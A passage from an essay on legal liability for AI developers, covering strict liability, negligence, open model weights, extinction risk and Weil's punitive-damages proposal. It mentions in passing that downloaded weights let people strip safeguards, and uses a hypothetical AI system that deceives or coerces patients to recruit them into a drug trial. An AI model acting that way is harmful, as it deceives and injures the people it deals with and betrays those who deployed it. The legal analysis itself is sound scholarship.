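Fletcher's comparison of risks distinguishes the examples better. Suppose ten of a model's 100 million users want to commit mass murder. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people without the model, the expected number of deaths is 10. If the model raises each person's chance to 1 in 100, the expected number is 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show that a release can impose a large risk even if almost every user is decent. The people at risk impose no comparable risk on the developer.

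The programming tutor, by contrast, adds only slightly to a danger that schools and textbooks already create. Fletcher would count that addition as background risk that everyone has to accept.

Guns are a harder case for Fletcher, since gunmakers help impose a one-sided risk on people who own no guns. Geistfeld would still not hold gunmakers strictly liable, because many people buy guns to defend themselves, and tort law already gives self-defence priority. Someone who reasonably defends himself against an attacker need not pay an innocent bystander he injures. A similar argument might protect the developer of a model that companies use to defend their computers. It would be much less persuasive for a capability whose defensive value was small compared with its power to kill.

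If liability rests on profit from sales, Keating's argument surprisingly seems to support strict liability more strongly for the e-mail tool than for the weapon. The argument requires losses that are regular and easy to spread. Suppose the e-mail tool has a million customers, and a thousand of them use it to spread malicious software, each doing $2,000 of damage a year. The company could cover the $2 million total by charging every customer $2 more a year. The losses from a single act of mass murder are neither regular nor easy to spread.

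If profiting from a product were enough to make a business liable for its misuse, telephone companies and computer makers would have to pay for frauds committed with their products. The Oregon court thought that holding the gunmaker liable would amount to enterprise liability, which it had already rejected as a sufficient reason for strict liability. Keating could reply that a business should bear only the costs typical of its own activity, and that fraud is not a typical cost of selling telephones or computers. This is sensible, but it means that profit alone does not justify liability. The crime must also have a closer connection to the product than that one of the customers was a criminal.

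### A rule for exceptional capabilities

Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule that would confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. The maker of the e-mail tool would not be strictly liable under it. Apart from the difficulty of deciding which capabilities qualify, the main legal obstacle to this approach is the rule that protects sellers.

Maryland's highest court made an exception to that rule in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (1985), after a robber shot Olen Kelley in the grocery store where he worked. The court refused to make gunmakers strictly liable in general, but it created a new form of strict liability for "Saturday Night Specials", cheap and easily hidden handguns that were too inaccurate and unreliable for the police, sport or home defence. Their chief use was crime, and the court thought that a company that sold them was more at fault than the person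 shot with one. It admitted that the category had no clear definition and listed factors for a jury to consider, such as barrel length, price and quality. Maryland's legislature later abolished this new liability.

The Maryland court's reasoning does not transfer easily to AI, because even very dangerous capabilities can have important lawful uses, such as vaccine research. However, an AI developer can often decide who can use a particular capability. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic gave a powerful recent model to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI lets people use its models for riskier cybersecurity work if they verify their identity.

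Strict liability for an exceptional capability would therefore give the developer a reason to find out who is asking for it, and need not keep it from everyone. Some honest researchers would face delays or refusals, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one than making a model cautious with every user.

A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, limits strict liability in another way, applying it at least to harm that arises from the inherent danger of building systems with "unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior". This plainly covers an agent that does far more damage than a criminal asked for. It less clearly covers a model that does exactly what a murderer asks, using an ability the developer had tested and understood. Excusing the developer in the second case would be odd, since that is when it knew most about what it was releasing.

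### When anyone can download the model

People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Ball still thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the additional risks, but said this could change.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), limits the publisher's five-year liability to reasonably foreseeable harm. Foreseeability should not be hard to prove for the most discussed dangers, because AI companies themselves acknowledge that people might seriously misuse their models, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

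The bill's general rule for frontier models mentions neither foreseeability nor a five-year limit. If the special provision replaces that rule for published weights, a developer would owe less after giving up control of a model than if it had kept the model on its own computers. If the provision only adds to the general rule, the five-year limit may have little effect. The drafters should specify which of these they intend.

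Five years may also be too long for some dangers and too short for others. Defenders may need only months to repair the software flaws that a model can find, after which the release adds little danger, but knowledge of how to make a biological weapon may remain just as dangerous after ten years. A fixed date does at least help a developer and its insurer know when their exposure ends.

The main objection is that openness also helps people prevent harm. Independent researchers can study a published model without asking its developer, and defenders can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Ramakrishnan cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reported that security experts generally agree that publishing security tools does more good than harm, partly because attackers often obtain such tools anyway. He adds that nobody yet knows whether AI will help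 attackers or defenders more.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens the argument from profit. People can download the model for free, so the developer cannot spread the cost of accidents through its price. The developer may have other income, but a liability rule that treated free and paid models alike could end open releases that save more people than they hurt.

Developers can preserve some of these benefits by giving defenders access before publishing the weights, or by letting outside researchers study a model without releasing it to everyone. These measures do not fully answer the objection, because a small hospital may not be on the developer's list, and researchers who need the developer's permission are less independent. The case for strict liability is strongest when a developer publishes a capability for mass killing that defenders could have used under supervision, and weakest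 when attackers already have similar tools and defenders do not.

### Dividing the loss

The criminal should have primary responsibility for compensating the victims, but he may have no money or never be caught. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to wreck $100 million of machinery. The deployer, the business that made the agent available to him, had carelessly switched off a safety check. The developer is strictly liable because the attack used an exceptional capability. A court assigns 70% of the loss to the criminal, who has no money, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the developer.

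Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole sum from any liable party, and that party can then claim contributions from the others. The table assumes that the deployer and developer divide the criminal's unpaid share in proportion to their own shares.

| Who bears the loss | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
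|---|---|---|
| Criminal | $0 | $0 |
| Deployer | $20 million | $67 million |
| Developer | $10 million | $33 million |
| Victims | $70 million | $0 |

The developer can fairly complain about paying more than three times its share. The victims would have a stronger complaint under several liability, because they would bear most of the loss despite having done nothing to cause it.

The model bill would make all frontier developers that contributed to a harmful model jointly and severally liable, from the company that trained the original to any that later made it more capable. They would divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The bill exempts businesses that merely use a model, as well as universities, but all of them remain liable under other laws. The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would instead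 authorise joint and several liability across the whole supply chain.

Protecting customers makes sense when they had no way to test the model, but less sense when a university carelessly removed the safeguards. Victims could still sue the university for negligence, but under the bill, a developer that has compensated them can seek contribution only from other developers. A better rule would let the developer recover from anyone whose carelessness made the harm possible. The developer should not pay at all if the university introduced the fault, as in Ramakrishnan's misdiagnosis example. Removing a safeguard is different, because it exposes a dangerous ability that the developer built.

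Other proposals would protect developers instead. Ball would let government-authorised private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and would protect certified developers from tort claims over their users' misuse. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would limit developers' liability for disasters, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Ball's plan might well prevent some misuse, but both proposals could leave victims with a claim only against a criminal who cannot pay. The Illinois bill could even protect a developer that had been merely careless, giving victims less than negligence law does.

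When someone misuses an ordinary capability, it seems fair to hold the criminal and anyone who was negligent liable. For the few capabilities that let one person kill thousands, the developer could act as a guarantor, paying the victims and then trying to recover the money from the criminal and any careless deployer. Its claim against a lone attacker would usually be worthless. But some wrongdoers are wealthy companies or governments, and a developer is much better placed than an injured family to pursue them.

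## What the moral arguments imply when harm cannot be compensated

A guarantor helps only if it has enough money and the people it owes are alive to receive it. Suppose the model at the waterworks kills a resident instead of making her ill. The developer can pay for her funeral and support her children, but it cannot pay her. If the model poisons a million people, the developer may run out of money before it has paid most of them. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim compensation, award it or pay it.

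More money would solve the problem of insolvency, because an insurer or a government could pay the million victims if the developer could not. It could help the dead resident's family but could not compensate her, and after human extinction no one would be left to compensate.

Tort law compensates poorly for even a single death. As Keating explains in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, a claim for injury in medieval England ended when either the victim or the wrongdoer died. In 1846 Parliament gave dependants a claim for the financial support they had lost, and American states copied the statute. Most American jurisdictions still award nothing for what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Killing someone can therefore cost less than injuring them. In New York City between 1984 and 1993, jury awards averaged over $1 million when the victim died and over $3 million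 when the victim was injured but survived.

### A ship, a cabin and a debt

Some philosophers and lawyers think that strict liability rests on a conditional permission, under which a person may impose a risk only if they repair any harm that results. If so, a person who causes harm that is beyond repair cannot meet the condition for imposing the risk.

The usual legal starting point is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1910. The steamship Reynolds finished unloading at Duluth in November 1905, when the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept her tied up through the storm, replacing each rope as it broke or wore through. The waves threw her against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court accepted that staying was prudent, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had held her there deliberately. If a disabled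 ship had merely drifted into the dock, its owner would have owed nothing. The majority compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it "when he became able to do so". Two judges dissented because they thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts to let ships use it accepts the risk of storms.

Joel Feinberg gave a similar example in a 1978 essay on euthanasia and the right to life. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was justified but had still infringed the owner's rights and owed him compensation.

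Neither example quite shows that the permission depends on repair. Suppose the hiker caught in the blizzard has no money and never will. He may still break in, because his life matters more than the furniture, whether or not the owner is compensated. He also owes the owner for the damage, but his permission doesn't depend on his being able to pay. A permission that does depend on repair needs a less urgent purpose, such as blasting for profit, that doesn't justify leaving a stranger with the loss.

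The law professor Robert Keeton called this idea "conditional fault" in 1959. He thought blasting was wrong only if the blaster did not provide for the people he injured. Simons, in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, describes such an activity as "permissible if you pay the price, otherwise not permissible". He adds that anyone permitted to act on this condition must show in advance that he can pay, for example by taking out insurance. He thinks that only some strict liability works this way, and that in other cases the activity is simply permissible and an injury creates a debt.

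In *Strict Liability Wrongs*, Keating (2014) instead locates the wrong after the injury and calls it "harming-without-repairing". His main example, discussed in *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* (Keating 2012), is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, a 1970 New York case about a cement plant that polluted its neighbours' land. On his reading, the plant did nothing wrong by causing pollution it could not feasibly prevent, but it would have wronged the neighbours by refusing to compensate them.

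Other scholars reject the idea that strict liability always responds to a wrong. Cappelletti, in *Justifying Harm-Based Strict Liability*, regards the failure to repair as a moral wrong but not a legal one. Goldberg and Zipursky (2016), in *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability*, hold that people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities can be liable without wrongdoing, because even careful people who do so unilaterally impose substantial and well-known risks on others (quoted in *Just Strict Liability*).

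This disagreement matters when nobody can repair the harm. If a careful blaster is unconditionally permitted to blast and owes compensation only once he injures someone, his inability to pay is bad luck for the victim but does not make the blasting wrong. His inability to pay does make it wrong if he is permitted to blast only on the condition that he compensates anyone he injures.

### From no repair to no permission

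Conditional permission suggests a short argument against activities that might do irreparable harm:

1. A company may impose this risk only if it will repair any harm that results.
2. Nobody could repair this harm.
3. Therefore the company may not impose the risk.

The first premise leaves a gap when no harm occurs. A company that releases a dangerous model that happens to harm nobody has nothing to repair, so it seems to have met the condition. Whether the release was permissible would then depend on luck, and the company could not know in advance. The duty to give advance assurance closes this gap. If I lend someone my car on condition that he pays for any damage, and he knows he has no money or insurance, he has taken the car on false terms even if he returns it undamaged. Similarly, a developer that promises to repair a harm it knows to be irreparable has given no assurance.

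The developer might propose an easier condition, that it must repair whatever can be repaired. It could do so by supporting the families of the dead, and the argument would fail. But the reason for attaching a condition was that strangers should not bear losses for the company's benefit, and they bear more of the loss when repair is impossible. It would be strange if the company needed less justification for risking people's lives than for breaking windows, which it may do only if it pays for them.

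This reply shows that irreparable harm makes a risk harder to justify, but not that a promise of repair is the only possible justification. A person might also agree to a risk or gain a great deal from it. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a company that risks irreparable harm needs a justification other than its willingness to pay, which falls short of a ban.

The second premise is also complicated by the fact that money fully repairs hardly any serious injury. Keating points out that someone who loses a leg can buy an artificial one, but this does not restore her as a new walking stick replaces a broken one. A family whose house burns down can buy another house but not recover its old life. If repair has to erase the harm, the argument rules out any activity that might cause someone to lose a leg, including blasting. If repair means doing what money reasonably can,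 the injured woman can receive a good part of it, a dead man's family can receive some, and after extinction no one can receive any. On this second reading, the argument grows stronger as less repair is possible.

Simons notices a further difficulty when the victim dies without relatives. A person who kills her carelessly breaches a duty he owed her while she was alive, so paying her estate can serve as a second-best response. But if someone who kills her despite taking care had only a duty to compensate her, no one is left to whom he owes it, so he would owe nothing for her death even though he would have had to pay for breaking her arm.

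### Nozick on compensation and fear

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian Robert Nozick asked why people should not be free to violate one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation. He thought of each person's rights as a boundary that others need permission to cross. One of his answers is that full compensation only makes the victim as well off as before, so the person who crossed the boundary keeps all the gain. A victim who had been free to refuse could have bargained for a share.

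Bargaining in advance can be unfair too. Keating imagines the dock owner in *Vincent* demanding a penny less than the ship is worth for use of the dock during the storm. He thinks the demand would be rational but unreasonable, because it treats the dock owner's property as more important than the ship.

Nozick's other main reason for prohibiting some acts, instead of allowing them with compensation, is fear. If anyone may break a stranger's arm and then pay for it, everybody has to live with the fear of a broken arm. Only those who are attacked get compensation, so the rest get nothing for having been afraid. The public therefore has a reason to prohibit acts that people would fear even if they were sure of being compensated. Killing is an example, since few people would be reassured by a payment to their estate. But fear cannot be the whole explanation, because a company that kept a deadly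 risk secret would be doing wrong without frightening anyone.

Almost everything people do involves some risk to others, so Nozick thought that those who prohibit an activity because it might cause harm must sometimes compensate the people whom the ban disadvantages. For example, if they stop an epileptic from driving because he might have a seizure, they should help pay for the taxis he then has to take. They owe nothing to someone who enjoys playing Russian roulette on strangers, because giving that up does not disadvantage him in ordinary life.

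A ban on a model that might kill everyone would cost its developer money. But if the ban applied equally to its rivals, the developer would not be barred from something everyone else could do, as an epileptic is when banned from driving. Patients hoping for treatments the model might discover have a stronger complaint. Nozick's principle doesn't really cover them, since it requires compensating people for what they themselves may no longer do. Their loss is a reason to ask whether the ban is justified at all.

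### Driving and medicine kill people too

The main objection to inferring a prohibition from irreparable harm is that it would also rule out driving and surgery, which sometimes kill people even when done carefully but which hardly anyone wants to abolish. Keating accepts this objection. The only way to prevent every accident in mining or driving is to stop the activity, and he thinks that would be worse than the accidents.

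Consent explains why surgeons may perform an operation that could kill the patient, even though no one could compensate her for her death. She may agree to the risk because she is likely to die without the operation. But pedestrians have not agreed to the risk of being run over, and people who have never used AI have not agreed to the risks of frontier models.

Shared benefit better explains why driving is acceptable. Suppose motor vehicles kill 1 in 10,000 residents of a town each year, but the ambulances and deliveries they make possible save 3 in 10,000. If vehicles lower every resident's risk of death, even someone whom a car later kills had good reason to accept them beforehand. Every resident must gain, not just the town on average, because, as Keating stresses, people have separate lives, and some die from risks whose benefits go to others.

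An AI developer could make the same argument. Suppose its research programme would reduce each person's chance of dying from disease over the next twenty years by 2 percentage points, but has a 1 in 200 chance of killing everyone. If people consider only their own chances of survival, each gains a net 1.5 percentage points or so, and it seems they should all accept a serious risk of extinction.

But this compares the programme only with having no programme. Suppose the developer could wait a year and use the time for safety work. Waiting would reduce the medical benefit by a twentieth and lower the chance of extinction to 1 in 1,000. The table shows the approximate change in each person's chance of survival, in percentage points.

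| Choice | Gain from better medicine | Loss from the risk of extinction | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait a year | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Everyone is better off if the developer waits, so shared benefit cannot justify a deadly risk when a safer option offers nearly the same benefit. It also cannot justify imposing the risk on people who gain too little. For example, someone who lives far from any hospital and gains only 0.3 points from the medicine is more likely to die if the programme goes ahead now.

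Scale also matters, both because more people die and because extinction leaves nobody to respond to the loss. In a world of 8 billion people, a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of death for each person gives the same expected number of deaths, 8 million, as a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies together. Each person's own risk is also the same. But separate deaths leave survivors who can raise the orphans, support the families and change whatever caused the deaths, which is part of why driving is tolerable.

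A company could also pay people in advance for the risk. Hurd raised this idea as an objection to Fletcher's theory, but Simons regards it as a workable remedy, even for activities that nobody would want to stop. Its advantage when harm cannot be compensated is that people would receive the money while they are still alive to use it.

The cost of paying everyone in advance would depend heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose people would typically accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death. Paying 8 billion people would cost $80 billion, which a group of very rich companies might conceivably afford. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 and the price rose in proportion, the cost would be $80 trillion, or most of what the world produces in a year. Many people would want more than a proportional increase. Some would refuse any amount, and sending them money anyway would not mean they had consented.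 Payment in advance might therefore help justify a very small risk of extinction, but hardly a large one.

### Precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent

Keating responds to irreparable injury by requiring more care beforehand. In *Vincent*, a court could decide after the storm who should pay for the dock, because money can replace a damaged dock. When people may die, he writes, "Fairness must be done ex ante", meaning before the harm occurs.

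He distinguishes three standards of precaution. Cost-justified precaution requires a company to keep reducing a risk until another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Feasible precaution requires it to reduce the risk as far as it can without endangering the long-term survival of the activity. American law applies this standard to workplace hazards and some air pollution. The safe-level standard requires the company to take precautions until no significant risk of devastating harm remains, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 applies this standard to pesticide residues in food.

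Suppose a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Six more months of testing would cost $5 million and reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of deaths would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the testing is worth $900,000.

| Standard | What it requires of the company |
|---|---|
| Cost-justified | No further testing, because it costs more than the harm it prevents |
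| Feasible | Further testing, as long as the business can survive the cost |
| Safe level | Further testing, and no release if the remaining risk is still significant |

Keating finds the safe-level standard in some product cases too. In 2001 a Wisconsin court held that latex gloves were defective because users did not expect protective gloves to make them seriously ill. According to trial evidence, between 5 and 17% of health care workers had developed an allergy to latex. Doctors had not known about the allergy when the plaintiff developed it, so the manufacturer could probably have defended the gloves under a cost-benefit test. The court's reasoning could help people whom an AI model injures in a way that no available test would have revealed.

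Many economists and lawyers regard precautions beyond the cost-justified level as irrational, because the $5 million might save more lives if a hospital spent it. Keating replies that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits. A serious injury damages a person's ability to pursue any goal, whereas most benefits help only with particular goals. In *Negligent Wrongs*, he borrows an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which a rescuer may break a drowning man's arm to save his life, but nobody may knock a man unconscious to give him complete knowledge of Shakespeare.

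This is a good reply to a company that endangers strangers for profit or convenience. It is weaker against a company whose model would prevent deaths from disease, because illness and death are also harms. The choice is then between protecting some people from the model and protecting others from disease, and giving priority to avoiding harm does not settle it.

Extinction also reveals a weakness in the feasibility standard. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution short of closing down, and there is still a 1 in 20 chance that its next model will kill everyone. The feasibility standard would let it continue. The cost-justified standard, usually the most lenient of the three, would stop it unless the model's benefits outweighed an expected 400 million deaths, or $4,000 trillion at $10 million per death. Keating accepts that feasible precaution may protect people less than cost-justified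 precaution when an activity is not worth carrying on at all. The safe-level standard, which he treats as the ideal, would stop the developer whatever the benefits. He does not think a one-in-a-billion chance of an allergic reaction makes a product unsafe, which is sensible when each reaction affects one person. But whether a risk of extinction counts as significant should also depend on how many people would die together.

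### When the developer dies too

Under Honoré's account of outcome responsibility, people who cause harm should acknowledge it and try to put it right. If a developer's AI caused human extinction, that would still be the developer's doing, but the developer would be dead and could do neither. It also would not be taking the rough with the smooth, because it would get the profits and the credit if its bet succeeded but lose only what everybody else lost if it failed. Honoré defended his system of forced bets partly by arguing that even losers are protected, because others are answerable for harming them. Nobody would have that protection after extinction, so this defence cannot show that the developer's bet is fair.

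In Fletcher's sense, risks are reciprocal when people impose comparable risks on each other, so a developer's risk does not become reciprocal just because its own staff would die too. A man who lets off fireworks in his block of flats endangers himself along with his neighbours, but they impose no comparable risk on him. His own danger may show that he did not expect a fire, but it does not make them safer. Two rival developers might impose reciprocal risks of extinction on each other, but that would not make the risks they impose on the rest of the world reciprocal.

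Fletcher's principle calls for the greatest security that everyone can share equally. A developer therefore cannot defend a risk by pointing out that everyone has the same chance of dying, because everyone would be more secure if the developer did not take the risk. Fletcher was willing to let the streetcars run because compensation would make up for the injured person's loss of security. Without compensation, his principle gives a reason to prevent the risk. Fletcher did not draw this conclusion, but to allow the risk he would need some other way of treating the people exposed to it fairly.

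Keating's argument from benefit is that a few people should not bear the harm from an activity that benefits many. Extinction would harm everyone rather than a few, but the burdens would still not match the benefits, because an investor who had enjoyed ten years of profits would lose the same as a farmer who had never used AI. The company also could not treat extinction as a regular cost of business and include it in its prices.

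Bramwell's harsher claim, that a machine should not run if it cannot pay for its damage, applies more easily here. The earlier objection, that a machine may be worth far more to the public than its owner earns, still has some force, but the people who enjoy the benefits are also the ones who would die. The developer would have to show that the people at risk gain enough to justify the danger to them, which is the test that driving may pass.

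The prospect of dying gives a developer's managers a selfish reason to be careful, but a company with 5,000 employees employs fewer than one in a million of the people it might kill.

### People who would never exist

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

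Liability gives a perverse result in this comparison. In a world of 8 billion people, the war that killed 99% would leave 80 million survivors, who could in principle claim for their injuries and the deaths of their relatives. The war that killed everyone would leave no claimants, so nothing could be recovered even though the loss would be greater.

Part of the problem is practical, since human extinction would leave no courts. But even a court that survived on another planet and controlled all the developer's money could not compensate the people who would otherwise have been born. Damages are supposed to put a victim in the position she would have been in without the wrong, and these people would never exist.

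Liability can protect people who do not exist yet, as long as they will exist later. Keating notes that a driver owes a duty of care to any child who might be crossing the road, without knowing which child that will be. Similarly, if a company buries toxic waste that poisons a girl born fifty years later, she can complain that the company made her ill. But someone whom extinction prevents from being born is never ill or injured, and has no life that a company could have made worse.

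Philosophers disagree about whether it would be bad if extinction prevented future people from ever living. Some think that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody, while others think that the absence of these people would be an enormous loss. The theory of liability cannot settle this disagreement, which affects how much society should sacrifice to avoid a small risk of extinction. But the deaths of 8 billion living people are already an overwhelming reason to avoid extinction.

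Extinction would also cause losses that are hard to describe as injuries to anyone. In a 2023 review of Keating's work for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Leslie Kendrick asks how his theory would treat irreplaceable losses such as the disappearance of a species. Keating prioritizes safety because of what injury does to people's ability to act, so it is unclear how his theory would account for the loss of every language and every unfinished piece of research. These losses help explain why extinction seems worse than the same number of separate deaths.

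### What a developer owes beforehand

Simons distinguishes two rights that a victim might have. In negligence, her basic right is not to be carelessly endangered, and damages are only one way to respect it. A court could also order the people endangering her to stop, or make them prove in advance that they can pay. In strict liability, her basic right is to be compensated for her injury, and nobody would want to stop the activity. A right to compensation is worthless if the harm is extinction, so a company must justify imposing that risk before it goes ahead. Strict liability cannot supply the justification, because it already assumes that the activity is permissible.

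The examples of driving and medicine suggest that a developer would have to show that the people at risk have agreed to the risk, or that each of them gains enough from the activity to make the risk worth accepting. It would also have to show that there is no safer way to obtain a similar benefit, and that it has reduced the danger well beyond the point at which further precautions cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. It cannot show any of this if it withholds its evidence about the danger.

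These demands do not prohibit every conceivable risk of extinction. Refusing to build a model could be dangerous if the model would have helped to stop a deadly pandemic. A developer that relied on this argument would need good evidence that the world was safer with the model than without it. The developer should not be the only judge of that evidence, because it stands to profit from a finding that the model makes the world safer.

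Feinberg's hiker had to decide for himself, because he could not find the cabin's owner in a blizzard. A developer that spends months training a model has time to consult other people. It may claim that it also faces an emergency, because a less careful rival will otherwise build the same model first. If that is true, and going ahead would make extinction less likely, the developer has a serious justification. But unlike a blizzard, a race between companies consists of their own decisions, and each can use the others as its excuse. A developer that makes this argument should at least have offered to wait if its rivals would.

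All these duties are owed to people alive now, and they can object only before the harm occurs. An ordinary claim for damages does not help them at that point, because nobody has been hurt yet.

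## Punitive damages, compulsory insurance and regulation as substitutes for compensation

A company is judgment-proof when a court could award more than the company can pay, and the damages it cannot pay do not deter it. This problem arises with accidents far smaller than one that would leave nobody to sue, and it can make strict liability a weaker deterrent than negligence.

### A company that cannot pay

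Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a new model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion, but earns more if nothing goes wrong. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the company, so its own expected loss is the same and it has no reason to give up the extra profit.

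Under negligence, the safer release gives the company a better chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. Suppose the company is worth $800 billion and would earn an extra $3 billion from the more dangerous release. Suppose also that a jury would excuse the safer release half the time but would never excuse the more dangerous one.

| | Safer release | More dangerous release |
|---|---|---|
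| Extra profit | $0 | $3 billion |
| Expected damage to other people | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Company's expected loss under strict liability | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Company's expected loss under negligence | $4 billion | $8 billion |

Under strict liability the company chooses the riskier release and takes the extra $3 billion, while under negligence it chooses the safer one, which saves it $4 billion in expected losses. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its managers that better testing might save the firm after a disaster, an argument they can't make under strict liability.

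However, extra care can never save a company more than it stood to lose, so negligence liability is limited too. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose how much to spend on safety. I calculated the last two columns from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus the company's expected loss if liable | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
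|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable company chooses the basic measures. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt either of the better ones, but on these figures that is true only of the advanced measures. If courts require those, the company pays $50 million and owes nothing, which is less than $60 million. If courts require the comprehensive measures, which are best for everyone, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it does better to take the basic measures and risk losing everything it has.

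Negligence also deters at the victims' expense. If the safer release in the trillion-dollar example goes wrong, strict liability gives the victims $800 billion of the $1 trillion they lost, while under negligence they have an even chance of getting nothing.

Liability can make a company more reckless after an accident. A company that expects a ruinous judgment in two years has little left to lose, so it may bet everything on a project that could earn enough to pay it. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection, and worries that an AI developer in financial trouble would do it by racing even faster towards superhuman AI.

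### Charging small accidents for large risks

Weil proposes making the company pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has the money. When a model causes an accident the company can afford to pay for, and the accident shows that something much worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

His standard example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill. The company presumably wouldn't have used the system unless it thought it was safe. The fault that harmed the patients could have done far more damage in a more capable or better-placed system.

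Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an accident like this and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 0.0001 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion. Nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe, so the court has to charge the company for that risk after the smaller accident. Because the smaller accident happens in only one of every hundred releases on average, the punitive damages must be $1 billion ÷ 0.01, or $100 billion. The company then expects to pay 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe that it imposes on others.

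Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing the total among plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award and N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the expected total of the losses that courts can compensate. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of the catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk of the catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries. The last fraction therefore directs most of the money to accidents like the one in the drug trial, and little to an accident caused by a misprinted dose.

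The formula gives $100 billion only if CT is an expected value. If the accident would do $10 million of harm and has a 1% chance of happening, CT is $100,000, and a single victim who suffers the whole loss receives $1 billion × 100, or $100 billion. But Weil also describes estimating CT as finding out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $10 million, the award is $1 billion, and the company's expected payment is $10 million for a risk that costs others $1 billion.

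Weil's figures in a commentary published by LawAI have the same gap. In his example, a hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the release carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. The $2 billion total is right only if the company was certain to have such an accident. If the chance was 1%, the total should be $200 billion.

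Dividing by the chance of the accident corrects the incentive, but it brings back the original problem, because a company worth $50 billion cannot pay $100 billion. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said he understood that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. If $10 billion is the most anyone could collect, the scheme charges the full $1 billion for this risk only if the smaller accident has at least a 10% chance of happening. Below 10%, the share of the risk that the company pays for shrinks with the chance of that accident.

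### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

The company in this example would pay $100 billion to somebody who lost $10 million, for a catastrophe that never happened. If damages exist to repair losses, this looks wrong for the reason Hurd gave about the safe hanging over the pavement. The people who might have died are no worse off, and they do not receive the money.

The payment under Weil's scheme makes more sense as the tax on risk that Hurd proposed as an alternative to liability, collected through a lawsuit. But a tax would charge every company that took the risk. Under Weil's scheme, ninety-nine companies that release equally dangerous models may pay nothing, while the hundredth pays for all of them. Their expected payments are equal, which is enough for deterrence. Anyone who thinks luck already plays too large a part in tort law will find this less satisfactory, because the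 company that pays may have been as careful as the rest.

The name "punitive damages" is also a problem, because such damages usually express condemnation, and Weil would allow them against a company that was not even careless. Current American law requires malice or recklessness, as he acknowledged on the podcast. Calling the payment a charge for risk would be fairer to the company. The law could also give the injured person a modest reward for bringing the case and put the rest into a fund for safety or for victims of later accidents. This would deter companies just as much, as long as the reward was large enough to make people sue.

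### What a jury would have to estimate

The jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was when the company released the model. Weil suggests listing the ways the model could cause one. For each, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model was capable of it, and the chance that the model would do it if capable. Adding up the expected harm from each gives a minimum, since there may be ways nobody thought of. The jury must use what the company knew or should have known at the time, and must not raise its estimate just because an accident followed.

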